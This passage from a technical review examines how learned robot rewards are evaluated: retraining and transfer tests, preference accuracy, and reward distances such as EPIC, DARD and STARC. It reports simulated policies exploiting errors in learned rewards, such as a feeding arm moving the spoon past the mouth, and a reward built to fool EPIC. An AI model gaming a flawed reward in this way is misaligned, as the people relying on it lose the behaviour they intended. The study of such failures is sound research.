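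Training can proceed differently under two rewards even if they have the same optimal policies. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward has the same effect as starting with different estimates of future return. One of two equally correct rewards could therefore produce a better policy after the same amount of training.

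### Differences that matter in new situations

Potential shaping stays harmless in a new environment if the reward depends on the state each step leads to, but many learned rewards depend only on the current state and action. Suppose such a reward gives 1.5 for trying to pick up the cup, and the gripper then wears out, so the cup always slips. Trying forever returns 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15, while pushing the cup returns 3, so the robot keeps trying and never delivers it. The full shaping formula, which includes the next state, gives each failed attempt 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, so a robot trained with it would push the cup.

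A learned reward can also contain an error that doesn't affect the robot's behavior until the situation changes. In the original corridor, a robot with a learned *b* of 1 waits, as it would with the true *b* of 2. If a slower person takes five steps to pass instead of three, waiting loses 3 points and driving on loses 2*b*, which is 4 points with the true *b* but only 2 with the learned one. The robot therefore drives past the person at close range, although it would wait with the true *b*.

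Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards a learner cannot distinguish using each kind of data, assuming unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the learner's formula predicts. Under the maximum-entropy model, a learner cannot use demonstrations to distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, or in how the reward for an action depends on its outcome, as long as the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to outcomes A and B equally often, rewards of 5 and 5 fit the demonstrations as well as rewards of 10 and 0. If the action always leads to A in a new environment, it is worth 5 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward for such an action can be wrong by any amount.

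Comparisons can narrow down the reward much further, provided the clips vary in length and the teacher's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. How often the teacher errs shows how far apart two returns are, while a perfect teacher may reveal only their order. For example, suppose the true rewards are 10 for placing a cup, 6 for pushing it and 0 for dropping it. Learned rewards of 10, 1 and 0 have the same order. If the robot drops the cup half the time when it tries to place it, an attempt is worth 5 on average under both rewards. The true reward then favours pushing, which is worth 6, but the learned reward favours trying to place the cup because it values pushing at only 1.

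### Accurate rewards and bad policies

The experiments by Tien and colleagues show how large the effect can be. In Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and made recordings of it with between 0% and 100% random actions. A program compared every pair of 324 recordings by true return, without errors, which gave 52,326 comparisons. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy on it for a million steps. The test comparisons came from 60 other recordings. The results are averages over three training runs:

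| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 95.4% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 98.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 95.4% | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Test accuracy was close to training accuracy, so the reward network had not just memorized its data. The last column shows that the training algorithm could solve the tasks when it had the true reward. But training might still have failed on the learned reward in particular. To check this, the researchers calculated the return of both policies under the learned reward:

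| Task | Learned return of the policy trained on the learned reward | Learned return of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In every task, the bad policy had a higher return under the learned reward than the good policy, which did the task properly. Better training on that reward would therefore not have led to the good policy.

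The same check gave the opposite result for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33.0% of attempts, and the policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 86.0%. But the policy trained on the true reward also had the higher return under the learned reward, 816 compared with 191, so training on the learned reward had missed a policy that scored much higher on that reward. Tien's group attribute this failure to reinforcement learning and expect longer and better-tuned training to fix it.

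With only 7,140 comparisons, HalfCheetah succeeded in 64.7% of attempts, but the learned reward gave a good policy and a mediocre one almost the same return. Choosing between the two learned rewards by success rate would have meant picking the one that was worse at distinguishing these policies.

The check can't prove that a reward is right, because a reward that ranks these two policies correctly could still give an even higher return to a third policy that behaves badly. The check also requires a good policy to compare with, which researchers usually have only in a benchmark. For a real task, they could instead use recordings of a person steering the robot well.

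### How a reward can pass 99% of comparisons and still fail

In nearly all of the Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the true reward is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, and the learned reward is minus its position, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. If the spoon ends 30, 20, 10 or 0 centimetres in front of the mouth in the test clips, both rewards rank every pair of clips the same way, so preference accuracy is 100%. But when the spoon is 30 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −30 and the learned reward is +30. A robot trained on the learned reward would move the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. The simulated arm learned to do much the same.

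Held-out comparisons come from the same kind of recordings as the training comparisons, so they miss errors in the learned reward outside those recordings. Policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward. If the reward is too high somewhere outside the recordings, training tends to lead the robot there.

A large number of comparisons can also cover little behaviour. The 1,770 test pairs came from just 60 recordings. If a behaviour occurs in one of every 100 episodes, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 recordings contains it, however many pairs the researchers form from them.

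Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reliably lead to a better policy. In tests with imperfect simulated teachers like those in B-Pref, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

Tien's group found that irrelevant inputs make the problem worse. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the reward network also received the joints' angles and speeds. High speed coincided with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the network had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

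Learned rewards can also fail when the reward network lacks information. When the network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4.0% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, even though it couldn't observe the food either. In the same experiment, a reward network with full information led to 97.3% success, compared with 60.3% in the main experiment. Results in Feeding therefore apparently vary a lot with the details of reward learning.

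The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked. First, they penalized the robot for leaving the situations in the recordings, but it found ways to exploit the penalty, and performance got worse. They also tried 50 rounds of collecting ten new episodes from the latest policy, adding comparisons of them to the data, and updating the reward and the policy. Afterward, test accuracy was still high and the policy was still poor. Christiano's team had found that collecting comparisons during training worked much better than collecting them all at the start, but these results suggest that it isn't always enough.

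### Later tests with misleading cues

The misleading cues in the experiments by Tien's group were accidental. Later researchers have deliberately designed tasks with misleading cues so that they can tell which cue a learned reward depends on.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti designed six small grid tasks for offline preference learning. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms down when it stops. If the recorded agents usually go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good predictor of success. A reward that depends on calm water can therefore rank the recordings well, but an agent trained on it can earn reward by stopping anywhere. The recordings included few failures, as real ones often do when failure is expensive, so they contained little evidence that calm water was the wrong cue.

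IMPEC, a preference learning method, chooses recordings that should reduce its uncertainty about the reward and sorts them into a ranking. If A is better than B and B is better than C, it adds the comparison of A with C without another question. A ranking of 30 recordings with no ties therefore gives 435 comparisons. With the same number of questions, IMPEC had an average true return of 17.65 on a task with a lava barrier, compared with 8.70 for standard preference learning. Its average was also higher on the other five tasks, but sometimes only slightly. When the task was to go to a particular door, both methods did badly, with 1.67 for IMPEC and 1.58 for the standard method.

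Most of the difference came from how often a run learned the wrong goal. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, which is only weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.082). More data also helped. The standard method still had some failures with six times as many comparisons as IMPEC started with, but was about as consistent as IMPEC when it had ten times as many.

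*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents clips. It splits each clip's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the preference. A stricter version, EC, also pushes the remainders of both clips towards the same reward.

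In their tests, a simulated arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. In the test, the colours are the other way round. The table shows preference accuracy for rewards that learned from camera images:

| Reward learner | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
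| Standard, one task, original colours | 83.3% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Standard, one task, swapped colours | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Standard, all four tasks, swapped colours | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| ReCouPLe-EC, all four tasks, swapped colours | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

The accuracy of the standard reward for pulling fell from 100% to 5.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had almost certainly learned to favour a colour. Learning from all four tasks without reasons raised its accuracy to 58.7%, because no single colour went with the larger cube in every task. Adding reasons then raised it to 98.0%. More than half of the improvement on this task therefore came from more varied data.

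The gains were smaller when Hwang and colleagues trained rewards on three Meta-World tasks and tested them on a new task, Pick-Place. The standard reward ranked 54.7% of pairs correctly, while ReCouPLe's two versions ranked 66.3% and 62.7% correctly. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.924 between accuracy under changed conditions and policy success in Meta-World. This correlation is encouraging for tests that deliberately break misleading cues, but the experiment compared only four methods.

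In the cube tasks, the reason names exactly the feature that the test depends on. A person may give a vague or incomplete reason, and a designer may not know which cues to swap in a test. Programs generated all the preferences and reasons, and the tests ran in simulation. ReCouPLe did not need a reason for every comparison, though. In a cube test without images, the stricter version of ReCouPLe ranked 78.3% of colour-swapped picking pairs correctly when a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, and 82.0% when all of them did.

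### When good behaviour is enough

Someone who wants a working robot can reasonably say that the reward only has to produce good behaviour where the robot will be used. Skalse's group argue that ambiguity in a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. They found that most kinds of data meet this condition when the aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment.

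The requirements are lower still for a finished policy. Suppose a factory arm correctly sorts 990 of 1,000 parts randomly sampled from normal production, and the success condition also rules out damaged parts. The factory then has good evidence that the arm will keep working if the policy and the kinds of parts stay the same. Errors in the learned reward for other objects, such as wine glasses, would not matter for this use.

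The reply holds only if the test covers the situations the robot will meet and the success condition covers what people care about. The policy could behave badly in a rare situation that the test leaves out.

Good behaviour is also not enough if people will reuse the reward. If the factory keeps training the arm on the learned reward, the policy may learn to exploit an error that it had not found when it passed the test. Training a new policy or using the reward on a different robot creates the same risk. A claim that a method has learned what people want is also a claim about the reward, so it needs evidence beyond the success of one policy.

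## Does the learned reward work for a new policy or a changed robot?

A learned reward that helped train one good policy often fails to train a second. In simulated walking tasks, new policies trained on a finished reward have stopped improving before reaching the expert's level, and a four-legged robot got a negative return. Changing the robot's body or surroundings is a harder test, and the outcome depends heavily on which inputs the reward uses. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

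### Why the original policy is a weak test

In online preference learning and classifier-based IRL, the policy and the reward change together. When the policy finds behaviour that the reward overrates, new comparisons or further classifier training can correct the reward, but only in states the policy visits. Suppose a robot in the corridor drives near the left wall early in training, the reward there becomes more accurate, and the robot then keeps to the middle. Nobody compares clips of it near the right wall, so the reward there could be far too high without affecting this robot. A new policy starts with random movements, so it may reach the right wall and learn to stay there.

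The classifier can also lose the corrections it learned for earlier, clumsier behaviour, because many methods train it mainly on the latest policy's steps. If the robot eventually copies the expert perfectly, the best classifier assigns every step a probability of 0.5, so a new policy trained on it would get the same reward for everything. Fu and colleagues point out that the classifier in GAIL is therefore unsuitable as a reward.

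### Freezing the reward and starting again

In a retraining test, researchers freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy by the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues that a method whose reward fails this test has learned a policy rather than a reward. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, for example with a better training algorithm or a different network.

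McKinney's group tested whether learned rewards could be used to train new policies on HalfCheetah. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, answered by a simulated teacher, and varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training raised the original policy's true return but lowered that of the new policies. A conventional evaluation, which measures only the original policy's return, would therefore have favoured the settings with the worse rewards.

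The clips may explain why. With 8 million steps of practice, most clips showed the robot already running well, while with 1 million they covered good and bad running more evenly. The researchers suspect that the clips from the longer practice left the reward unreliable for the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside half, so the original policy rarely visited the outside half. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same either way, so comparing only their scores would have missed the effect of averaging.

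Averaging helps because it makes extreme errors rarer. If each network gives the roughly 200 outside cells random rewards centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5, the highest will typically be about 14. That is above the highest true reward of 10, so the outside half looks better than the inside. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 2.2 and the highest outside reward to about 6. Real networks share some of their errors, so averaging helps less than this.

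The paper charts average returns but gives no overall failure rate. In a smaller grid, more practice did not noticeably harm retraining, so the HalfCheetah result may not hold everywhere. In the grid experiments, the researchers calculated the new policies directly from the frozen reward instead of training them by trial and error, so bad training cannot explain the failures.

### What EvIL changed

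Classical IRL fully trains a policy on each candidate reward before adjusting the reward, so every round tests whether the reward works for retraining. Newer methods save time by alternating small changes to the reward and the policy, but they skip this test. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by giving a standard classifier-based method 100 expert demonstrations per simulated robot, then training new policies on its final reward. The new policies earned a negative return on Ant and stopped improving at a mediocre level on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid.

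Their improved version, IRL++, trains the classifier on behaviour from the whole of training, so its data still includes early mistakes. It also uses five classifiers, each trained on data from a different policy, and averages their rewards. It restarts policies from scratch, often at first and then less and less. The restarted policies go through the clumsy early stage again, which corrects the reward there too.

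New policies trained on IRL++ rewards did much better, although training was slow on Walker and Ant. All the changes were made at once in the main comparison, so it doesn't separate the effects of the ensembles and the policy resets.

The full EvIL method adds a potential-shaping term to the finished reward to speed up training. It finds this term by evolution, testing 64 candidates in each of 300 generations and favouring those under which a new policy improves fastest. This takes 19,200 shortened training runs, which is practical only in a simulator that needs little compute. With the added term, new policies on Hopper and Humanoid matched or beat the expert, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than with the standard method.

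Potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so this last gain over IRL++ must come from easier training. Some of the earlier shortfall in retraining was therefore a training problem. The check by Tien's group can help distinguish such problems from errors in the reward.

### Retraining results depend on the details

Training length can affect whether a reward works for a new policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct hand-written rewards, then trains new policies on the corrected versions. Most of the corrected rewards still worked with new seeds and longer training. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, the new policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used to correct the reward. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as those earlier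 ones. This is sensible advice, but a reward that needs this limit could also fail with a more powerful algorithm.

The choice of score also affects which reward ranks best. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 recorded voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. A simple weighted sum of features gave the most realistic complete routes, while neural-network rewards gave routes 12 to 14 times too long. But when the researchers froze the rewards and trained new agents in simulation, agents trained on the neural-network rewards reached about 59% of their goals, and those trained on the weighted sum did worst. An agent can reach its goal by an unrealistic route, so a retraining test that counts only arrivals can give a high score to a reward that describes the captains' choices badly.

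### Changing the robot or its surroundings

A transfer test also trains a new policy on a frozen reward, but first changes the robot or its environment. Fu's group ran one in an artificial world with 16 states and four actions, where random rules determined which state followed each action. The agent earned one point for any action in one particular state. The researchers learned one reward that depended only on the state and another that depended on both the state and the action.

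The state-only reward matched the true one, apart from a constant. When the researchers changed the rules of movement, it still led to an optimal policy. The state-action reward led to a policy only slightly better than acting at random.

The reason lies in the classifier. In the basic version of adversarial IRL, the classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

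where f is the learned reward for an action and π is the probability that the current policy takes it. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 1/2, so f must equal ln(π). If the expert turns left at some point 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, the learned rewards are −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right. These numbers record what the expert did there, not what the expert was trying to reach. If a wall later blocks the left turn, the reward still favours turning left.

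To separate the goal from the route, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here s and s' are the states before and after the step. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping and can encode which way the robot should go. After training, the researchers discard h and keep g. If g also depended on the action, it could encode this too, because the state and action together usually determine where the robot ends up. A g that depends only on the current state gives the same reward whichever way the robot turns.

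Fu et al. proved that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour will work under any rules of movement, provided that the true reward is also state-only and the possible moves link the states closely enough. The second condition fails, for example, if a robot on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step and so alternates between black and white. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.9 on black squares and a penalty of 1 on white ones would not change which route is best, so no demonstration would reveal them. If the learned reward included them, a robot that could stand still would stay on a black square to collect the bonus. Demonstrations by a robot that can stand still remove this ambiguity.

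### The ant with two disabled legs

In a larger test, Fu's group learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant that ran forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an ant trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8.

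Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test. Their own method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on the action but also steers the policy towards states from which it has more influence over what happens next. This is meant to stop the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly. The scores are averages of five runs:

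| Method | Healthy ant, original policy | Disabled ant, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 935.1 | 432.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 645.9 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 271.3 | 175.5 |
| EAIRL, state and action | 641.1 | 348.4 |

On the disabled ant, the state-only reward reached about 41% of the true-reward score in both papers. In Qureshi's tests, the state-action version of adversarial IRL did better than the state-only version on the healthy ant but worse in the transfer test, so evaluating only on the healthy ant would have led to choosing the version that transfers worse.

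The state-only reward also may not capture the true reward's penalty for forceful movements. Qureshi and colleagues report that the ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. The same problem would affect a robot arm whose owner wants it to move gently. EAIRL's result suggests that a reward can include actions and still transfer, but the evidence covers only one change to the ant and one to a maze.

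The table is an imperfect test of transfer because its two columns differ in more than the number of working legs. The first gives scores for the policy trained alongside the reward, and the second gives scores for a new policy. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred on a healthy ant too, as it did in Sapora's retraining tests. Training a new policy on the healthy ant would separate the effect of retraining from that of losing legs. The maze gives clearer evidence that the state-action reward had encoded a route. When Fu's group moved the wall, that reward led the agent along its old path, which was now blocked.

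Sapora's group tried less drastic changes. In one test, the robots took a random action 5% of the time. In another, the researchers varied limb length and joint range, with ten variants per robot. New policies trained on EvIL's rewards beat behaviour cloning in both tests. However, behaviour cloning involved no training on the changed robots, which partly explains its low scores.

### When theory promises transfer

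Comparing robots that move differently but pursue the same goal can separate what the demonstrators want from what is easy for the robots. Suppose a robot always passes a table on the left. It may be avoiding something on the right, or it may turn left more easily. If a second robot that turns right more easily also passes on the left, the first explanation becomes more likely.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this idea into a guarantee. Each expert leaves some changes to the reward undetectable, and a second expert helps by ruling out some of them. Earlier work required only that the two experts together leave nothing undetectable except a constant. That is enough with perfect knowledge of their behaviour, but not with a limited number of demonstrations, as in the earlier example of two nearly identical environments. The new guarantee therefore depends on how different the robots are:

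regret in a new environment ≤ e / (C × sin²(θ/2))

Here, e is how far the experts fall short of the best possible behaviour under the learned reward, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The angle θ measures how different the two sets of undetectable changes are. Reducing θ from 60 to 10 degrees makes the bound 33 times weaker.

When the demonstrations come from only one expert and the reward is not restricted, for example to depend only on the state, the theory guarantees transfer only for small changes to the robot. These might include a slightly worn gripper, but probably not two disabled legs.

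The researchers tested the two-expert result in a small grid where wind pushed one expert north and the other east. Stronger wind made the experts' situations differ more, and the learned rewards then worked better both in a south wind and with rotated controls.

The guarantee is far too loose to certify a real robot. With four actions and γ = 0.9, one version of the bound contains a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million, so e would have to be tiny. The bound describes the worst case, and transfer may succeed even if the conditions are not met. The theory also assumes that both experts have the same true reward, which may not hold if people want a heavy robot to stay further away than a light one.

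### Few tests on real robots

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents IRL as a more generalizable alternative to copying demonstrations. There is little direct evidence for or against this on physical robots. Recent manipulation papers often test the learned reward on a new robot or task without using it to train a new policy.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) comes closer than most papers to testing this, though only in simulation. Its method produces the reward as the last step, and the paper tests how well that reward supports control in a maze and in a kitchen with a Franka arm. For two harder manipulation tasks, pushing a block and turning a pen in a robotic hand, it tests only whether the reward distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

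*GenFlowRL* (2025) derives a reward from videos of human hands and tests it on a real XArm7 arm in four tasks, including pouring and folding. The researchers moved the arm along paths that matched the human demonstrations, and the reward rose steadily. A reward that increased with time would also have passed this test. No policy was trained on the reward in this test, so it doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward.

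*Grana* (2026) transfers a reward model for assembling a toy aeroplane from one real robot, YAM, to another, Tianji. After adapting to ten labelled recordings from Tianji, the model predicted progress on a scale from 0 to 9 with a typical error of 0.452, compared with 0.556 for the best competing method. This shows that the model can track progress on another robot with little new data, but the test did not include using the reward to train Tianji.

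Such training takes a lot of time and supervision, but it is possible for short tasks. The PACT policies described earlier needed about an hour each on a real arm, with a person ready to take over. At that rate, training five new policies for one frozen reward would take about five hours, plus time for the test episodes. Without a person to step in, training would probably take longer and be more likely to cause damage.

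## Can a reward be scored without training a policy?

Researchers can score a learned reward directly, by comparing it with the true reward or with people's rankings of behaviour. This usually takes far less computation than training a policy, and poor policy training can't distort the result. But every score depends on the behaviour they choose for the comparison. In one maze experiment, a reward scored better than all the learned rewards and still produced one of the two worst policies.

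### EPIC in three steps

Multiplying a reward by ten or adding potential shaping changes its numbers but not which policies are optimal. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores these harmless changes. They call it EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and it works as follows:

1. Remove any potential shaping from both rewards. For a step from state s to state s' with action a, calculate

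C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γm

where M(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and m is the average of M(s) over all states.

2. Choose a set of steps on which to compare the rewards, called the coverage distribution, and calculate C for both rewards on each step.

3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two lists of numbers and convert it to a distance:

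distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The cup example shows how the first step works. Potential shaping changed the reward for picking up the cup from 0 to 1.5. Suppose that the cup can only be on the table or in the gripper, and that nothing earns a reward before shaping. After shaping, picking the cup up earns 1.5, putting it back −2.3, leaving it on the table −0.3 and holding it −0.5. The average is 0.6 from the table, −1.4 from the gripper and −0.4 overall. For picking up the cup,

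C = 1.5 + 0.9 × (−1.4) − 0.6 − 0.9 × (−0.4) = 0

which is the value without shaping.

In the third step, a correlation of ρ = 1 gives a distance of 0, ρ = 0 gives √(1/2), or about 0.71, and ρ = −1 gives 1. The scale is uneven, since lowering the correlation from 1 to just 0.98 raises the distance from 0 to 0.1.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that a test of the trained policy misses. Gleave's group designed two rewards for a small grid, one of which heavily penalizes falling off a cliff. The same route is best under both rewards if the agent always moves where it intends to, but if it sometimes slips, the cliff reward favours a route further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

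### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and the regret is the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. K must be large enough that neither policy makes any step, at any time, more than K times as often as the step occurs in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a step that the distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not apply. This version of the guarantee also requires a finite number of states and actions.

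The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and ‖R‖ = 1, a distance of 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9998, still allows a regret of up to 160. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the regret can't exceed 200 anyway.

EPIC did better in practice. Gleave's group tested it in a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from data generated with the true reward, then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table also includes Mirage, a reward they designed to fool EPIC. They calculated the distances from either random movements or a mixture of random and expert movements in the original maze.

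| Reward | Distance, random movements | Distance, mixed movements | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
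| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, the EPIC distance clearly separated the two that worked from the two that didn't, even in the changed maze. It ranked the two good rewards in the wrong order there, since the one learned from comparisons had the larger distance but the better return. The test was also small, with only four learned rewards and one changed maze. Still, EPIC revealed a problem that the usual evaluation would have missed, because the policies trained alongside the two IRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as training on the true reward.

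Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movements rarely reach that spot, so Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017. The mixture of expert and random movements often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal, which raised the distance to 0.397. Gleave's group therefore recommend covering a broad range of plausible steps, but nobody knows in advance where a learned reward has such a spot.

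### How DARD uses the robot's dynamics

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that no single step could connect. For a robot arm, this includes calculating the reward for jumping between completely different postures in a fraction of a second. The training data contain no such jumps, so the learned reward for them is close to arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a method that avoids most of these impossible steps. DARD uses a model of the environment's dynamics to predict where each action would lead, and takes the averages over those outcomes. It then calculates a correlation and a distance as EPIC does.

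"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tested DARD on Reacher, a two-jointed arm task. Policies trained on a reward fitted to a potential-shaped version of the true reward earned a return of 82.3, while policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned 32.8. With random movements as the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.182 for the fitted reward and 0.165 for the one learned from comparisons, so EPIC rated the worse reward slightly better. The DARD distances were 0.050 and 0.064, which is the right order but a small gap for such a large difference in return.

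In a second task, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One reward was correct for all possible steps and random for impossible ones. Its EPIC distance was 0.642 and its DARD distance was 0, and policies trained on it did well. The reward learned from comparisons had a DARD distance of 0.110, nearly twice as high as in Reacher, but policies trained on it did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. A distance that is harmless in one task can therefore be serious in another.

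DARD also worked with a dynamics model learned from data. But it assumes the dynamics won't change, so it is a poor choice for predicting what happens if a leg breaks. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using it when nearby steps have almost the same reward, as often happens in robotics. Suppose an arm moves one millimetre per step and the reward is minus its distance from the goal in metres. The best and worst actions then differ in reward by at most 0.002, so an error of 0.01 in the learned reward hides the difference.

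### STARC's objections and its own construction

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticize both EPIC and DARD. They argue that EPIC's guarantee compares regret with the size of the rewards when it should compare it with the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. If the best possible policy earns 101 points and the worst earns 100, losing one point is the worst possible result, but it looks minor next to a return of 100. They also prove that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, so a positive distance doesn't prove that anything is wrong. DARD has no proven limit on regret, and it can still give a positive distance to rewards that differ only for impossible steps.

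STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. One version works like this:

1. Choose a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculate its average return V from every state. Replace each reward with

c(s,a) = average of [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')] − V(s)

where the average covers the states s' that the action can lead to. The result is how much better the action is than what the fixed policy would do on average. This removes potential shaping, and also differences in how the reward for an action depends on its outcome if the average stays the same.

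2. Divide the numbers by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, so that multiplying a reward has no effect.

3. Calculate the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, which ranges from 0 to 2.

Suppose the true rewards are 10 for placing a cup, 6 for pushing it and 0 for dropping it, the learned rewards are 10, 1 and 0, and the episode ends after one choice. A random policy averages 5.33 under the true reward and 3.67 under the learned one. Subtracting these averages gives 4.67, 0.67 and −5.33 for the true reward, and 6.33, −2.67 and −3.67 for the learned one. After each list is divided by its Euclidean norm (7.12 and 7.79), the distance between them is 0.54. The distance isn't zero even though both rewards rank the three actions the same way, because they lead to different choices about when to risk dropping the cup.

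A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. For other distances, the guarantee works in both directions:

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

The worst-case regret is the most true return a robot can lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward, measured as a fraction of the gap in true return between the best and worst possible policies. L and U are positive constants that don't depend on which rewards are compared. The worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, and any other measure with this property can differ from STARC only by constant factors. Like EPIC's basic guarantee, the proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

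Skalse's group compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norm. The choice of norm matters a good deal, since a different one reduced the correlation to 0.052 when combined with EPIC's canonicalization step.

STARC is harder to calculate for a robot, because the states are continuous and researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that had random potential shaping. The real distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, and two other wrong rewards fell in between, so the order was right. They think the 0.90 estimate was too high because random errors always add to the distance.

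### Using human rankings instead of a true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC measure the distance to a true reward, which people rarely have outside benchmarks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward with a person's ranking of trajectories, which are recordings of complete behaviour. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

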